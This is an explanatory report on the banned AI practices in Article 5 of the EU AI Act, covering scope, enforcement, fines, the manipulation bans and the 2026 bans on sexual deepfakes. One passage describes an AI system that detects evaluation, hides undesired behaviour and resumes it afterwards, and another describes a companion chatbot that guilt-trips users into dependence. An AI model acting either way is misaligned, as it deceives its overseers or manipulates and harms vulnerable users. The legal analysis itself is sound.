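# Prohibited AI practices under Article 5 of the EU AI Act

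## What Article 5 bans, whom it binds and how it is enforced

The Artificial Intelligence Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. Most face no duties, some must disclose that they are AI, and high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applications, are lawful but must meet strict requirements. Article 5 covers the highest level of risk. It bans practices that EU legislators judged incompatible with fundamental rights, although several of the bans have exceptions. Because the Act is a regulation, it binds companies and public bodies directly in every member state.

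Article 5 contains ten bans. The list below condenses the amended text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The lettering is irregular because a 2026 amendment inserted two bans after point (b).

| Point | Practice | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Manipulating or deceiving people so that their behaviour changes and significant harm is likely | 2 February 2025 |
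| (b) | Exploiting age, disability or a social or economic situation to similar effect | 2 February 2025 |
| (ba) | Making realistic intimate or sexual material of an identifiable person without explicit consent | 2 December 2026 |
| (bb) | Making child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| (c) | Social scoring that leads to unjustified, disproportionate or out-of-context bad treatment | 2 February 2025 |
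| (d) | Predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | 2 February 2025 |
| (e) | Building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV | 2 February 2025 |
| (f) | Inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| (g) | Sorting individuals by biometric data to infer race, beliefs, sexual orientation and certain other traits | 2 February 2025 |
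| (h) | Live remote biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, outside narrow exceptions | 2 February 2025 |

The European Commission's *AI Act* web page counts nine, because it treats (ba) and (bb) as one.

Several of the bans depend on what counts as biometric data. Article 3(34) defines it as personal data that comes from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as facial images or fingerprint data. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has nearly the same definition but also requires that the data allow or confirm the person's unique identification. Because the AI Act has no such requirement, a recording of how someone types or walks can be biometric data under the Act even if nobody could identify the person from it.

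The Commission's 2021 proposal had a shorter list of bans: manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring by public authorities, and live biometric identification by police. In its negotiating position of June 2023, the European Parliament also sought bans on predictive policing, scraping faces, sorting people by sensitive traits, and reading emotions at work, in education, in policing and at borders. It wanted to ban live identification in public places without exception. The final Act of June 2024 adopted most of these changes in narrower form. Police kept their exceptions for live identification, the emotion ban was limited to workplaces and education, and the crime prediction ban was limited to predictions based on profiling or personality alone.

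Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the two newest bans, though its main purpose was to simplify the Act and postpone parts of it. The Official Journal published it on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cite the spread of "nudification" apps and an urgent need for an explicit ban. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) objects that the legislators rushed the additions and bypassed the Article 112 review, the Act's own procedure for revising the list. The older bans give providers little guidance on how to comply, while the new ones come with a paragraph on safeguards.

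### Whether Article 5 reaches the system at all

Anyone checking a system has four points to settle before turning to a particular ban.

Article 5 applies only to AI systems, which Article 3(1) defines as machine-based systems that have some degree of autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The inference requirement excludes software that merely executes rules written by people (Recital 12). A benefits office that ranks claimants with a fixed points table drawn up by its own staff is therefore outside Article 5, but it would come within its scope if it trained a model on past fraud cases to do the same job.

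Nine of the ten bans apply to placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. The main guide to these terms is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), hereafter the Guidelines. Placing a system on the market means making it available in the Union for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether for money or free, and whether by download, through the cloud or inside a physical product. Putting a system into service means supplying it to a deployer for first use, or for the supplier's own use. For example, a public authority that builds its own tool to predict fraud among recipients of household allowances has put it into service, even though it never sold the tool. The Act does not define "use", but the Commission interprets it broadly to cover any stage of the system's life and any misuse,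 foreseeable or not.

Point (h), on live identification, bans only use. A manufacturer can sell such a system in the Union without breaching Article 5, and a police force can put up cameras capable of live identification. The breach occurs when someone runs the matching for law enforcement outside the permitted cases. Points (d) to (g) contain a smaller limit, as they ban putting a system into service only "for this specific purpose". Because the bans on placing on the market and putting into service concern the Union market, a European firm may build a forbidden system and sell it for use elsewhere. EDRi lists this among the Act's unresolved problems.

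A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, which the European Commission takes to mean being responsible for deciding to deploy the system and for how it is used. When employees use a system under their employer's procedures, the employer is the deployer, and it remains so if it hires contractors to run the system. One body can be both provider and deployer, as the benefits office that built its own model would be. The Act also covers firms outside the Union if they place a system on the Union market or if people in the Union use its output.

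Some of the bans, as they apply to law enforcement, are based on the treaty article on data protection, where Ireland and Denmark have opt-outs. Ireland may decide not to apply the rules on live identification by police, and Denmark may decide not to fully apply the bans that have that legal basis.

### The exclusions

The last threshold question is whether an exclusion applies. The widest exclusion covers AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It depends on purpose, so a private contractor that runs live face matching for an intelligence agency is outside the Act. The Act does cover ordinary police work and the work of Europol and Frontex, the Union's police and border agencies. Because the excluded purpose must be exclusive, a company that offers one product to both intelligence services and police must comply as its provider, although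 the intelligence service may still use the product for its own purposes. If an army lends a system to the police, even briefly, the Act applies to the police use.

Civil-society groups, including the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, opposed this exclusion during the negotiations as a blanket exemption for the most intrusive users. The Guidelines partly answer this objection. They cite an EU Court of Justice ruling that a state cannot make EU law inapplicable merely by taking a measure in the name of national security, and they note that road safety and the administration of justice do not count as national security. But that ruling, *Privacy International* (2020), concerned telecoms companies that had to hand data to security agencies, and the Court could apply EU law because private firms processed the data. The AI Act's exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", which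 appears to rule out the same reasoning. Outsiders can still argue that a system's purpose was not exclusive, but they will seldom have the facts to support this. A separate exclusion covers foreign authorities that use AI in law enforcement cooperation with the Union, provided they offer adequate safeguards for fundamental rights.

The Act has two exclusions for research. One covers systems built and put into service solely for scientific research, such as a study of how people respond to subliminal stimuli. The other covers research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, so a developer may experiment in the laboratory with techniques that would be unlawful in a consumer product. This second exclusion expressly does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The European Commission gives the example of a municipality that wants to test facial recognition in the streets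 during carnival, with volunteers for the system to find. Using volunteers does not exempt the trial, so the municipality must comply in full unless it works within a regulatory sandbox (a supervised testing scheme) or under the Act's special regime for real-world tests. Treating street trials differently from laboratory work makes sense because the cameras would also capture the faces of passers-by.

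Private individuals have no deployer duties when they use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity. A face-recognising camera at one's own front door, for example, is exempt even if the owner has to pass footage to the police. The exemption does not cover a freelancer or a doctor at work. According to the Guidelines, it does not cover anyone engaged in crime either, even without economic gain. Article 2(10) contains no exception for crime, so this is the Commission's interpretation, and a defendant could contest it. The exemption protects only the user, and the system's supplier keeps all the duties of a provider.

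Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, but not if they fall under Article 5. Supplying a system free of charge still counts as placing it on the market if it is done as part of a commercial activity. A hobbyist might therefore argue that they have not placed a system on the market, but a company that publishes a model to win customers would struggle to argue this.

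### General-purpose systems and forbidden uses

The provider of a general-purpose system, such as a chatbot or an image generator, cannot know everything customers will do with it. The European Commission still holds that providers must not market a system that is reasonably likely to behave, or be directly used, in a prohibited way. It expects them to build in effective and verifiable safeguards against foreseeable misuse, as far as is feasible and proportionate. It also expects them to exclude prohibited uses in their terms and to tell deployers what human oversight the system needs. For a chatbot that might manipulate its users, this means safe design, technical restrictions and clear information before launch.

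A provider can do less to prevent a prohibited use when the ban depends on the setting. For example, the provider of a general-purpose system that can read emotions may not know whether a customer runs it in a shop, where the ban does not apply, or in an office, where it does. The Commission accepts that the provider may then have to rely mainly on instructions and contractual limits. But a provider that learns of a customer's prohibited use, from a report or from its own checks on a platform it controls, must take appropriate action. It does not have to watch everything its customers do, and the Commission warns against general monitoring.

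The terms of use do not protect a provider that neglected safeguards it could have built, nor do they protect the deployer. An employer that uses AI to read its workers' emotions breaks the law whether or not the supplier's contract allowed it, because Article 5 bans use as a separate act and companies cannot contract out of that ban. If anything, a prohibition in the contract weakens the deployer's position, since the deployer can hardly claim ignorance. The Commission also expects deployers not to bypass a provider's safeguards.

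For the first eight bans, most of these duties on providers come from the Commission's interpretation of "placing on the market", so a provider could dispute how far they go. The 2026 amendment added a test of reasonable and adequate safeguards to Article 5 itself, but only for the two bans on sexual material.

### Systems that fall just outside a ban

Systems that fall outside Article 5 are often still high-risk under the Act, including emotion recognition outside workplaces and schools and much credit scoring. The European Commission expects most systems that benefit from an exception to a ban to be high-risk, which means that providers must manage risks and data quality and deployers must ensure human oversight. A system for deciding who gets welfare benefits is normally high-risk too, but if it meets every condition of the social scoring ban, nobody may market or use it. The Act lets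 some providers show that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, but Article 5 still applies to that system.

Firms whose systems narrowly avoid a ban currently have few of the duties that the high-risk requirements were meant to impose on them. The European Parliament and Council postponed those requirements to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include biometrics, employment and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

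Other laws still apply, and they can forbid what Article 5 allows. An employer that uses emotion recognition on its staff for medical or safety reasons may be exempt from the ban on emotion recognition in Article 5, but it still needs a legal basis under the GDPR to process the data. It must also comply with employment law, which member states may make more protective of workers. A trader that scores its customers may commit an unfair commercial practice under consumer law even if the scoring doesn't meet the conditions for social scoring under Article 5. Equality law forbids discrimination regardless of the technology used. Article 5(8) preserves all such prohibitions, so an exception in Article 5 does not permit anyone to break them.

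### What weight the Guidelines carry

The European Commission acknowledges in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) that the Guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission approved the draft on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply, as C(2025) 884, and formally adopted the Guidelines on 29 July 2025 as C(2025) 5052. It has promised to review them in the light of experience, but in October 2026 its web page on the Act still referred to the 2025 Guidelines and mentioned no update. The Guidelines predate the two newest bans and do not cover them, so the nearest official explanation of those bans is in the recitals of the Digital Omnibus.

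The Guidelines matter more in practice than their status suggests. Article 99 requires member states to take them into account in their rules on penalties and enforcement, and a national regulator with no case law to follow will probably consult them first.

Paragraph 57 of the Guidelines is therefore important. In it, the Commission concludes that the bans "should be interpreted narrowly" because breaches of Article 5 interfere most with the freedoms of others and attract the highest fines. The size of the fines is a good reason, since people facing them should be able to tell in advance what the law forbids. But serious interference with people's freedom would seem to be a reason to read a ban broadly. Paragraph 51 also requires an interpretation in the light of fundamental rights, and the Court could well give that more weight. A company that relies on a narrow reading in a borderline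 case is therefore taking a risk that the Guidelines cannot remove.

### Complaints, authorities and dates

Enforcement falls mainly to market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that enforce the Act's rules on AI systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor fills this role for the Union's own institutions. An authority can act on its own initiative or on a complaint, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain, even if the system did not affect them. If a case has effects beyond one country, the authority must inform the Commission and its counterparts in other member states. The Commission can then decide, under a Union safeguard procedure, whether the system is a prohibited practice, so that its legality does not vary between member states.

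The Digital Omnibus moved some of this work from national authorities to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The AI Office now has sole charge of AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It has the same role for AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. When a national authority asks it to act on such a system, it has four months to say whether it will. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists systems for police and border control among the exceptions that stay with national authorities. Other companies that deploy a system the AI Office supervises also remain under national supervision. For example, the AI Office would handle a complaint that a leading developer's own chatbot manipulates its users, but the national regulator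 would handle a complaint about an employer who misuses the same chatbot.

The bans applied well before the means to enforce them did. They have applied since 2 February 2025, including to systems already on the market, but the rules on penalties applied only from 2 August 2025. The Guidelines point out that the bans had direct effect during those six months, and that an injured person could ask a national court for an injunction. Other means of enforcement came later still. The Guidelines give August 2025 for enforcement as well as penalties, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2026 for the start of enforcement. The timeline is more convincing because it lists what applied in 2025 chapter by chapter. It shows that only the article on confidentiality was in force from the chapter on market surveillance, which also contains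 the right to complain and the procedure for dangerous systems. The courts were therefore the surest way to enforce a ban during the eighteen months from February 2025 to August 2026.

### How large a fine can be

The maximum fine for breaching Article 5 is EUR 35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), the maximum is the lower of the two amounts (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter XII*).

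| Annual worldwide turnover | 7% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| EUR 2 billion | EUR 140 million | EUR 140 million |
| EUR 200 million | EUR 14 million | EUR 35 million |
| EUR 20 million (SME) | EUR 1.4 million | EUR 1.4 million |

The percentage exceeds the fixed sum once turnover passes EUR 500 million. Below that point, the maximum can be very large relative to turnover for a company too big to be an SME. For the middle firm, EUR 35 million is 17.5% of turnover. SMEs have fewer than 250 staff and, as a rule, a turnover of no more than EUR 50 million. When a firm with a turnover of EUR 60 million has just outgrown the category, its maximum rises from a few million euros to EUR 35 million, which is more than half its annual turnover.

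The 2026 amendment dealt with this jump for other breaches of the Act by extending the "whichever is lower" rule to small mid-caps, the class of companies just above SMEs, for the two lower tiers of fines. The maximum for Article 5 has not changed, and *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the same figures for the new bans on sexual material. Actual fines may be far lower. Authorities must weigh the gravity and duration of the breach, the number of people affected, intent or negligence, cooperation, and any fine already imposed for the same conduct. Each member state decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined. The limit for EU institutions is EUR 1.5 million.

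### The record up to December 2026

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, and many were late. The European Parliament and Council gave the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Italy gave market surveillance to its national cybersecurity agency in a law of September 2025. A Danish act of 2025 assigned supervision of the bans to three bodies, including the Agency for Digital Government. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a newspaper report of 6 August, found that Denmark had still not named a national supervisor and had no route for complaints, but this gap probably concerns the rules that began to apply that month.

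No decision or fine under Article 5 seems to have drawn public attention by early December 2026. This is weak evidence of inactivity, since authorities can open cases without announcing them. The member states' annual reports to the Commission on their fines should eventually give a better count. The best-known related investigations concern AI-generated sexualised images. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* records formal inquiries by the Commission, the Irish data protection authority and two British regulators. These inquiries opened before the new bans in points (ba) and (bb) applied, and the British regulators do not enforce the AI Act, so none of them is a first test of those bans.

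The Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models serve to enforce a different chapter of the Act, though news reports often confuse them with the enforcement of Article 5. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of turnover or EUR 15 million. The Commission was not enforcing Article 5 when it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A month earlier, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) noted complaints that enforcement of the Act as a whole was slow and under-resourced. Those complaints are relevant to the bans too, because the AI Office now has to handle both the bans and the rules on general-purpose models.

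## Testing for manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable people and sexual deepfakes

Points (a) and (b) of Article 5 concern AI that leads people into harmful behaviour, so an investigator has to work out how a system affected someone's choices. The newer points (ba) and (bb) concern AI that makes sexual material, and whether they apply depends mostly on what a system can produce and what its provider did to prevent it.

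### The conditions of the manipulation ban

Point (a) applies only if an AI system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The technique must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to someone else. The European Commission also looks for a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. If any of these elements is missing, the ban does not apply.

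Subliminal techniques work outside conscious awareness, for example through images shown in a video too briefly for the viewer to notice. Manipulative techniques exploit biases or moments of weakness, for example by using personal data to tailor messages to someone's anxieties. These techniques can fall under the ban even when people notice them, because people may still be unable to resist. Deceptive techniques rely on false or misleading information, and the European Commission gives the example of a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to run a scam. Labelling a deepfake as artificial lowers the risk of deception, but the deepfake can still breach point (a) if it meets the other conditions.

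An AI system can learn manipulative techniques because its training data contain many examples of them, or because human raters favour answers that use them. The European Commission holds that the ban covers these learned techniques even if the provider did not intend the manipulation. The word "purposefully" in the Act fits this reading badly. The phrase "the objective, or the effect" means that the distortion need not be intended, but "purposefully" describes the technique itself, and a provider could argue that a technique nobody chose has no purpose. The Commission answers that a technique qualifies if it "objectively" aims to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice. It makes an exception for incidental manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely.

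Paragraph 73 of the Guidelines extends this reasoning to deception by an AI system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, suspends its undesired behaviour, and resumes it afterwards. The Commission considers this particularly dangerous because it defeats human oversight, and concludes that the ban may apply if significant harm is reasonably likely. It does not explain whose decision the system distorts. The most natural candidate is the tester, who approves a system they would have rejected if the results had been accurate. The harm then falls on later users, which point (a) allows for, since the person harmed need not be the person deceived. By contrast, a chatbot that merely invents facts now and then may fall outside the ban if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards, and if nobody intends or deploys it for sensitive fields such as health or elections.

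Material distortion means a substantial effect on behaviour that undermines a person's free choice. The European Commission draws on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law against misleading and aggressive selling, to assess it. Under that directive, an authority must prove that a practice was likely to affect an average consumer's decision, but not that it changed what anyone bought. An authority applying point (a) likewise asks whether the technique would probably impair the choices of an average member of the group the system affects. The authority may also examine the effect on specific individuals, because an average is a poor guide when a system adapts to each user.

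The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Bruises and temporary discomfort are not normally significant, but the European Commission considers the harm significant when a system incites people to self-harm. For cases in between, it considers how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, whether the effects accumulate, and whether they can be reversed.

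The causal link depends partly on what the provider could have foreseen and what precautions it took. The European Commission illustrates this with a well-being chatbot that is meant to promote healthy habits but leads some users to exercise to excess without rest or water, until one has a heart attack. The provider breaches the ban if it could reasonably expect some users to follow the chatbot's advice and took no appropriate measures to prevent this. The provider is not responsible if a user becomes depressed because of personal events it could not have known about.

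### How the ban on exploiting vulnerable people differs

Point (b) bans AI that exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, whatever technique it uses. The ban applies if the exploitation materially distorts behaviour, or aims to, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. An authority need not show that the person's ability to make an informed decision was appreciably impaired, because the European Commission regards that ability as already reduced in these groups. One of the Commission's examples is an AI toy that offers children digital rewards for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. The toy exploits children's curiosity and wish for rewards without concealing anything.

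The list of vulnerabilities is closed, but its last category, a "specific social or economic situation", is broad. It can cover people in extreme poverty, members of ethnic or religious minorities, and people who are temporarily unemployed, heavily indebted or without secure migration status. The European Commission explains that loneliness and grievances do not count because anyone may experience them, but a system that exploits them may still breach point (a). Advertisers may use loose signs of wealth, such as the model of someone's phone, but may not use AI to target predatory loans at desperate people in poor postcodes.

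A system can serve a vulnerable group badly without exploiting it. An app that blind people cannot use, for example, is inaccessible but not exploitative. Nor is it exploitation if a system treats poor people worse solely because its training data are biased. The European Commission takes a stricter view if the provider or deployer knows that the system unlawfully discriminates against them and is likely to cause significant harm, but does not correct it. What a provider or deployer knows can therefore decide a case under point (b), even though intent is not required.

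### A companion chatbot under both tests

Suppose a company sells a companion chatbot, an app that acts as a friend or partner. The chatbot remembers personal details and sends affectionate messages. When users try to log off, it tells them it will be lonely without them.

| User and effect | What the provider does | Point (a) | Point (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely adult enjoys long conversations | Never used log-off messages | No breach | No breach |
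| Lonely adult becomes dependent and suicidal | Ignores reports of dependence | Probable breach | No breach |
| Lonely adult becomes dependent and suicidal | Removed the messages, tests for dependence and intervenes | Probably no breach | No breach |
| Child of 13 withdraws from friends and becomes anxious | Ignores reports of dependence | Possible breach | Probable breach |
| Adult with an intellectual disability spends their savings on virtual gifts | Lets the chatbot play on the disability to sell them | Possible breach | Probable breach |

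In the lonely adult's case, the chatbot's human manner is not enough for a ban. The European Commission says the bans do not cover a companion designed to be appealing and engaging, provided that it uses no other manipulative practices likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. The log-off messages are such a practice, since they work through guilt and arguably deception. Under the text of the Act, an authority would then have to identify a decision that the messages distorted. Dependence is a condition rather than a decision, so the best evidence would concern particular choices, such as staying online all night, renewing a subscription or breaking with friends. The Commission is less demanding and also accepts distorted behaviour.

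The ban depends on the harm as well as the technique. It does not apply if the adult only loses a few nights' sleep and pays for an extra month. The harm is clearly significant if months of compulsive use end in suicidal behaviour, an outcome the European Commission includes in its example of a companion app. Even then, point (b) does not apply, because the adult's only vulnerability is loneliness, which that point does not cover.

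The threshold for harm is lower when the user is a child. The European Commission lists anxiety, unhealthy attachment and hampered social development as possible harms, and it warns that a risk acceptable for adults is often unacceptable for children. The provider's defence that it designed the app for adults may fail if the system detects signs that a user is young and exploits them, since the Commission applies point (b) to a general chatbot that exploits the discontent of migrants who "happen to be" among its users. Point (b) is harder to apply if a child gets past serious age checks and the system treats them like every other user. Point (a) would then fit better, because the manipulation does not depend on age.

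Safeguards can affect whether the prohibition applies, but only if they address the technique. A provider that removes the log-off messages, limits long sessions and directs users in crisis to human help can argue that any remaining manipulation is incidental and that it could not have foreseen the harm. That argument is much weaker if the provider keeps the messages and adds a warning to the welcome screen.

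### Persuasion and ordinary advertising

The European Commission describes lawful persuasion as being open about its aims, giving accurate information and leaving people free to weigh it. A shop is persuading customers if it recommends products based on their stated preferences and lets them adjust those preferences, but manipulating them if it covertly reads their emotions and offers more expensive goods when they are most likely to buy. A language course may use subliminal techniques if its students know about them and freely agree. Doctors may also use such techniques in treatment, with the patient's explicit consent and in line with medical standards.

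Recital 29 of the Act confirms that advertising is not manipulative in itself, and using AI to personalise it does not change that. In the companion app, a banner for a discounted annual plan is ordinary advertising. The same offer comes closer to manipulation if the companion presents it to a distressed user as a proof of affection.

Much commercial practice lies between persuasion and prohibited manipulation. The European Commission describes persuasion as aligning the interests of both sides, a standard that many advertisements would fail. That alone does not make them unlawful under Article 5, because its other conditions must also be met, and significant harm will usually be missing. A company that sends its staff fake phishing emails as security training deceives them on purpose but does not breach the ban. If a covert sales technique costs each customer a few euros, consumer law is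 the more likely remedy.

### Whether an authority can prove a breach

The main objection to both bans is that the harm threshold and the causal link make violations hard to prove. The companion chatbot's messages, for example, differ from user to user, the provider holds most of the records, and people who seek it out may already have been depressed. Even a careful study might fail to separate the app's effect from the troubles that led people to it.

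The European Commission says it is enough that distortion of behaviour and harm are reasonably likely, even if neither has happened. It adds that a precautionary approach is particularly warranted for children, older people, people with disabilities and disadvantaged groups when there is uncertainty and a potential for significant harm.

Likely harm is easier to prove when the danger is visible in a system's output. An authority whose testers repeatedly get a chatbot to encourage self-harm has much of its case without finding a victim. Harm that builds up slowly is harder to prove, because the authority must still show that the system's design tends to make people dependent. The Act also sets no numerical threshold for "reasonably likely" harm. An app that seriously harms one in 2,000 users is unlikely to harm any particular user, but it will harm a thousand people if it has two million users.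 The well-being example suggests that the European Commission would count such harm as reasonably likely, since the example refers to harm that only "certain users" would suffer.

Precaution is a weaker answer to the objection, because point (b) does not mention it and the Guidelines are non-binding and elsewhere call for a narrow reading of the bans. A company facing a large fine would contest a finding that rested on doubt. The Commission also notes that a system's opacity may affect the conclusion on causation, but does not say which side this should favour. The objection is therefore strongest for gradual psychological harm to adults, and much weaker for children or for a chatbot that openly incites violence.

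### How the Grok scandal led to the 2026 bans

Points (a) and (b) are a poor fit for "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, because both points require a system to distort someone's behaviour. The user of such an app gets what they asked for, and the woman in the picture makes no decision that the app could distort. The Guidelines list the generation of child sexual abuse material among the harms relevant to point (b), but don't explain whose behaviour the system distorts.

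The gap became a political problem in late December 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok gained image-editing functions on the social network X. Seck and Maier's *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* (2026) describes large numbers of sexualised deepfakes of women and girls being created and shared directly on the platform. Authorities almost immediately opened investigations into X under the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. ComplexDiscovery's *Three Jurisdictions, Two Weeks* attributes the new ban to this surge of images, and notes that the ban intervenes before posts have to be removed, by targeting the systems that make the images.

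The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus did not include a ban on nudification apps or child sexual abuse material. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Council, which represents the member states, added one in March 2026, and Parliament adopted an equivalent ban on non-consensual intimate content at the same time. They reached a provisional deal on 7 May. According to Stanciuc's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026), Parliament's vote in June was 423 to 57.

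According to the summary in the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), even the provisional text made developers liable for non-consensual nudes only if their system lacked reasonable safety measures or was marketed for creating them. Some accounts made the deal sound stricter, such as Euronews (2026), which reported that developers of large AI models would be directly responsible if their systems were used to create such images.

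### What material the new bans cover

Point (ba) covers realistic images, video, audio or similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or shows the person engaged in sexually explicit activities. Under Recital 12 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), realism concerns the face, voice or body, whatever the setting. A believable nude of a real politician on the moon would therefore qualify, even if the body looked nothing like the politician's own. Cartoons and pictures of people who do not exist do not qualify. Partial nudity is also outside the ban if no intimate parts are visible, so a tool that puts a stranger in a bikini may fall outside the ban even if the result is humiliating.

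The person depicted can make the material lawful by consenting, but the consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and must cover that particular generation or manipulation. Agreeing to pose for a nude photograph, for example, is not consent to have an AI system turn it into a sex scene. The European Parliament and Council make an exception for doctors who need such images to treat a patient who cannot consent, for instance in an emergency.

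A provider whose system is intended for making intimate material should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. That does not settle who must prove consent or its absence after an image has spread. In Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*, the critic Semenzin argues that the burden should fall on whoever creates or shares the image, and that victims should not have to prove they never agreed. The recital supports this for providers, but neither it nor Article 5 expressly shifts the burden of proof to users.

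Under paragraph 1b, editing an existing intimate picture does not count as manipulating it under point (ba) if the edit neither increases the exposure of intimate parts nor alters the nature of the sexual activity. The European Parliament and Council give as examples changing the background, brightening the picture and adding a text heading. Someone who adds a victim's name to a real intimate photograph would therefore not breach point (ba), though other laws may well forbid it.

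Point (bb), on child sexual abuse material, is stricter. It has no consent exception, it covers wholly synthetic material, and paragraph 1b does not apply to it. Its only exception is for conduct that national law permits through a "without right" defence, such as police investigations or tests of whether a system complies with the ban. This may affect developers of detection software. The Guidelines describe generating such material to train detection models as legitimate, but only for the purposes of points (a) and (b), so a developer who does it now also needs a defence under national law.

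### When a provider or deployer breaches them

A provider breaches the new bans if it markets or puts into service a system whose intended purpose is to make the prohibited material, such as an app advertised as a way to undress people. A general image generator can also breach them if its design or capabilities make such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome without significant technical modification, and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. If a short prompt reliably turns holiday photographs into nudes, the provider is likely in breach. If someone downloads an open model and retrains it extensively on pornography, the original provider probably is not in breach, but whoever markets the retrained version is.

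A deployer breaches the bans only by using a system for the purpose of making the material, which includes getting round a lawful image generator's safeguards to make it. An advertising agency that uses a badly protected generator for ordinary campaigns does not breach Article 5, even if the generator accidentally produces a nude.

Stanciuc's claim that the prohibition covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose is too simple, because a teenager who makes a fake nude image of a classmate at home may be able to rely on the exemption for personal use. The exemption would not apply if the act is a crime under national law and the courts accept the Commission's view that the exemption does not cover crime. Until the courts accept that view, criminal law is the safer route against individuals.

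### The dispute over "reasonable and adequate" safeguards

Makers of general image tools will find it hardest to judge how good their safeguards must be. *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (April 2026), by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argued that the ban should apply only to systems whose providers neither implement adequate safeguards nor take corrective action after misuse. The group feared that a broader ban would harm open-source AI. The final text is stricter because it requires safeguards that both prevent the material and correct observed or reported misuse. A provider that released its model without filters could therefore be in breach even if it responds quickly to complaints.

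The European Parliament and Council partly addressed the concern about open-source AI by accepting in recital 12 that which measures are reasonable depends on the system and how the provider releases it. A company that runs an image generator on its own website can monitor for abuse and block accounts, which the publisher of downloadable model weights cannot do. The publisher can still clean the training data and train the model to refuse abusive requests. The recital lists these measures along with prompt filters, content classifiers and reporting channels, but makes none of them compulsory.

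The recital and the article also differ on how well the measures must work. Paragraph 1a requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material. Under the recital, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. No filter stops every attempt, so providers will prefer the recital. A court would give more weight to the article, although it could use the recital to decide what "reliably" means. A provider that has recorded its tests, including attempts to get round its own filters, will be better placed under either wording.

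On 2 December 2026, the day the bans began to apply, the Commission published draft guidelines on them and invited comments until 8 January 2027 (European Commission, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*). The same day, it used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep nudification apps from spreading through their services. A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the Union, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). That is too soon to judge the ban, but the count provides a baseline for measuring its effect.

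## Testing systems that score people, predict crime, read emotions or infer sensitive traits

Points (c), (d), (f) and (g) of Article 5 concern AI that draws conclusions about people, such as whether a benefit claimant is honest, whether a teenager will turn to crime, or what religion a stranger holds. An authority looks at the data the system uses, the conclusion it draws and, for social scoring, how the person is treated afterwards. The bans can apply whether or not the system influences anyone's choices. Most of these systems profile people, meaning they automatically process personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their health, reliability or behaviour. Profiling is often lawful, and each ban covers only part of it.

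### Social scoring

The ban on social scoring began as a response to China. *Scoring EU citizen in the AI era*, a study by the Brussels AI institute FARI, quotes Commissioner Thierry Breton as saying that China used such scores to control individuals. The study adds that the Chinese system was far from fully implemented. The final text of point (c) covers private firms as well as governments.

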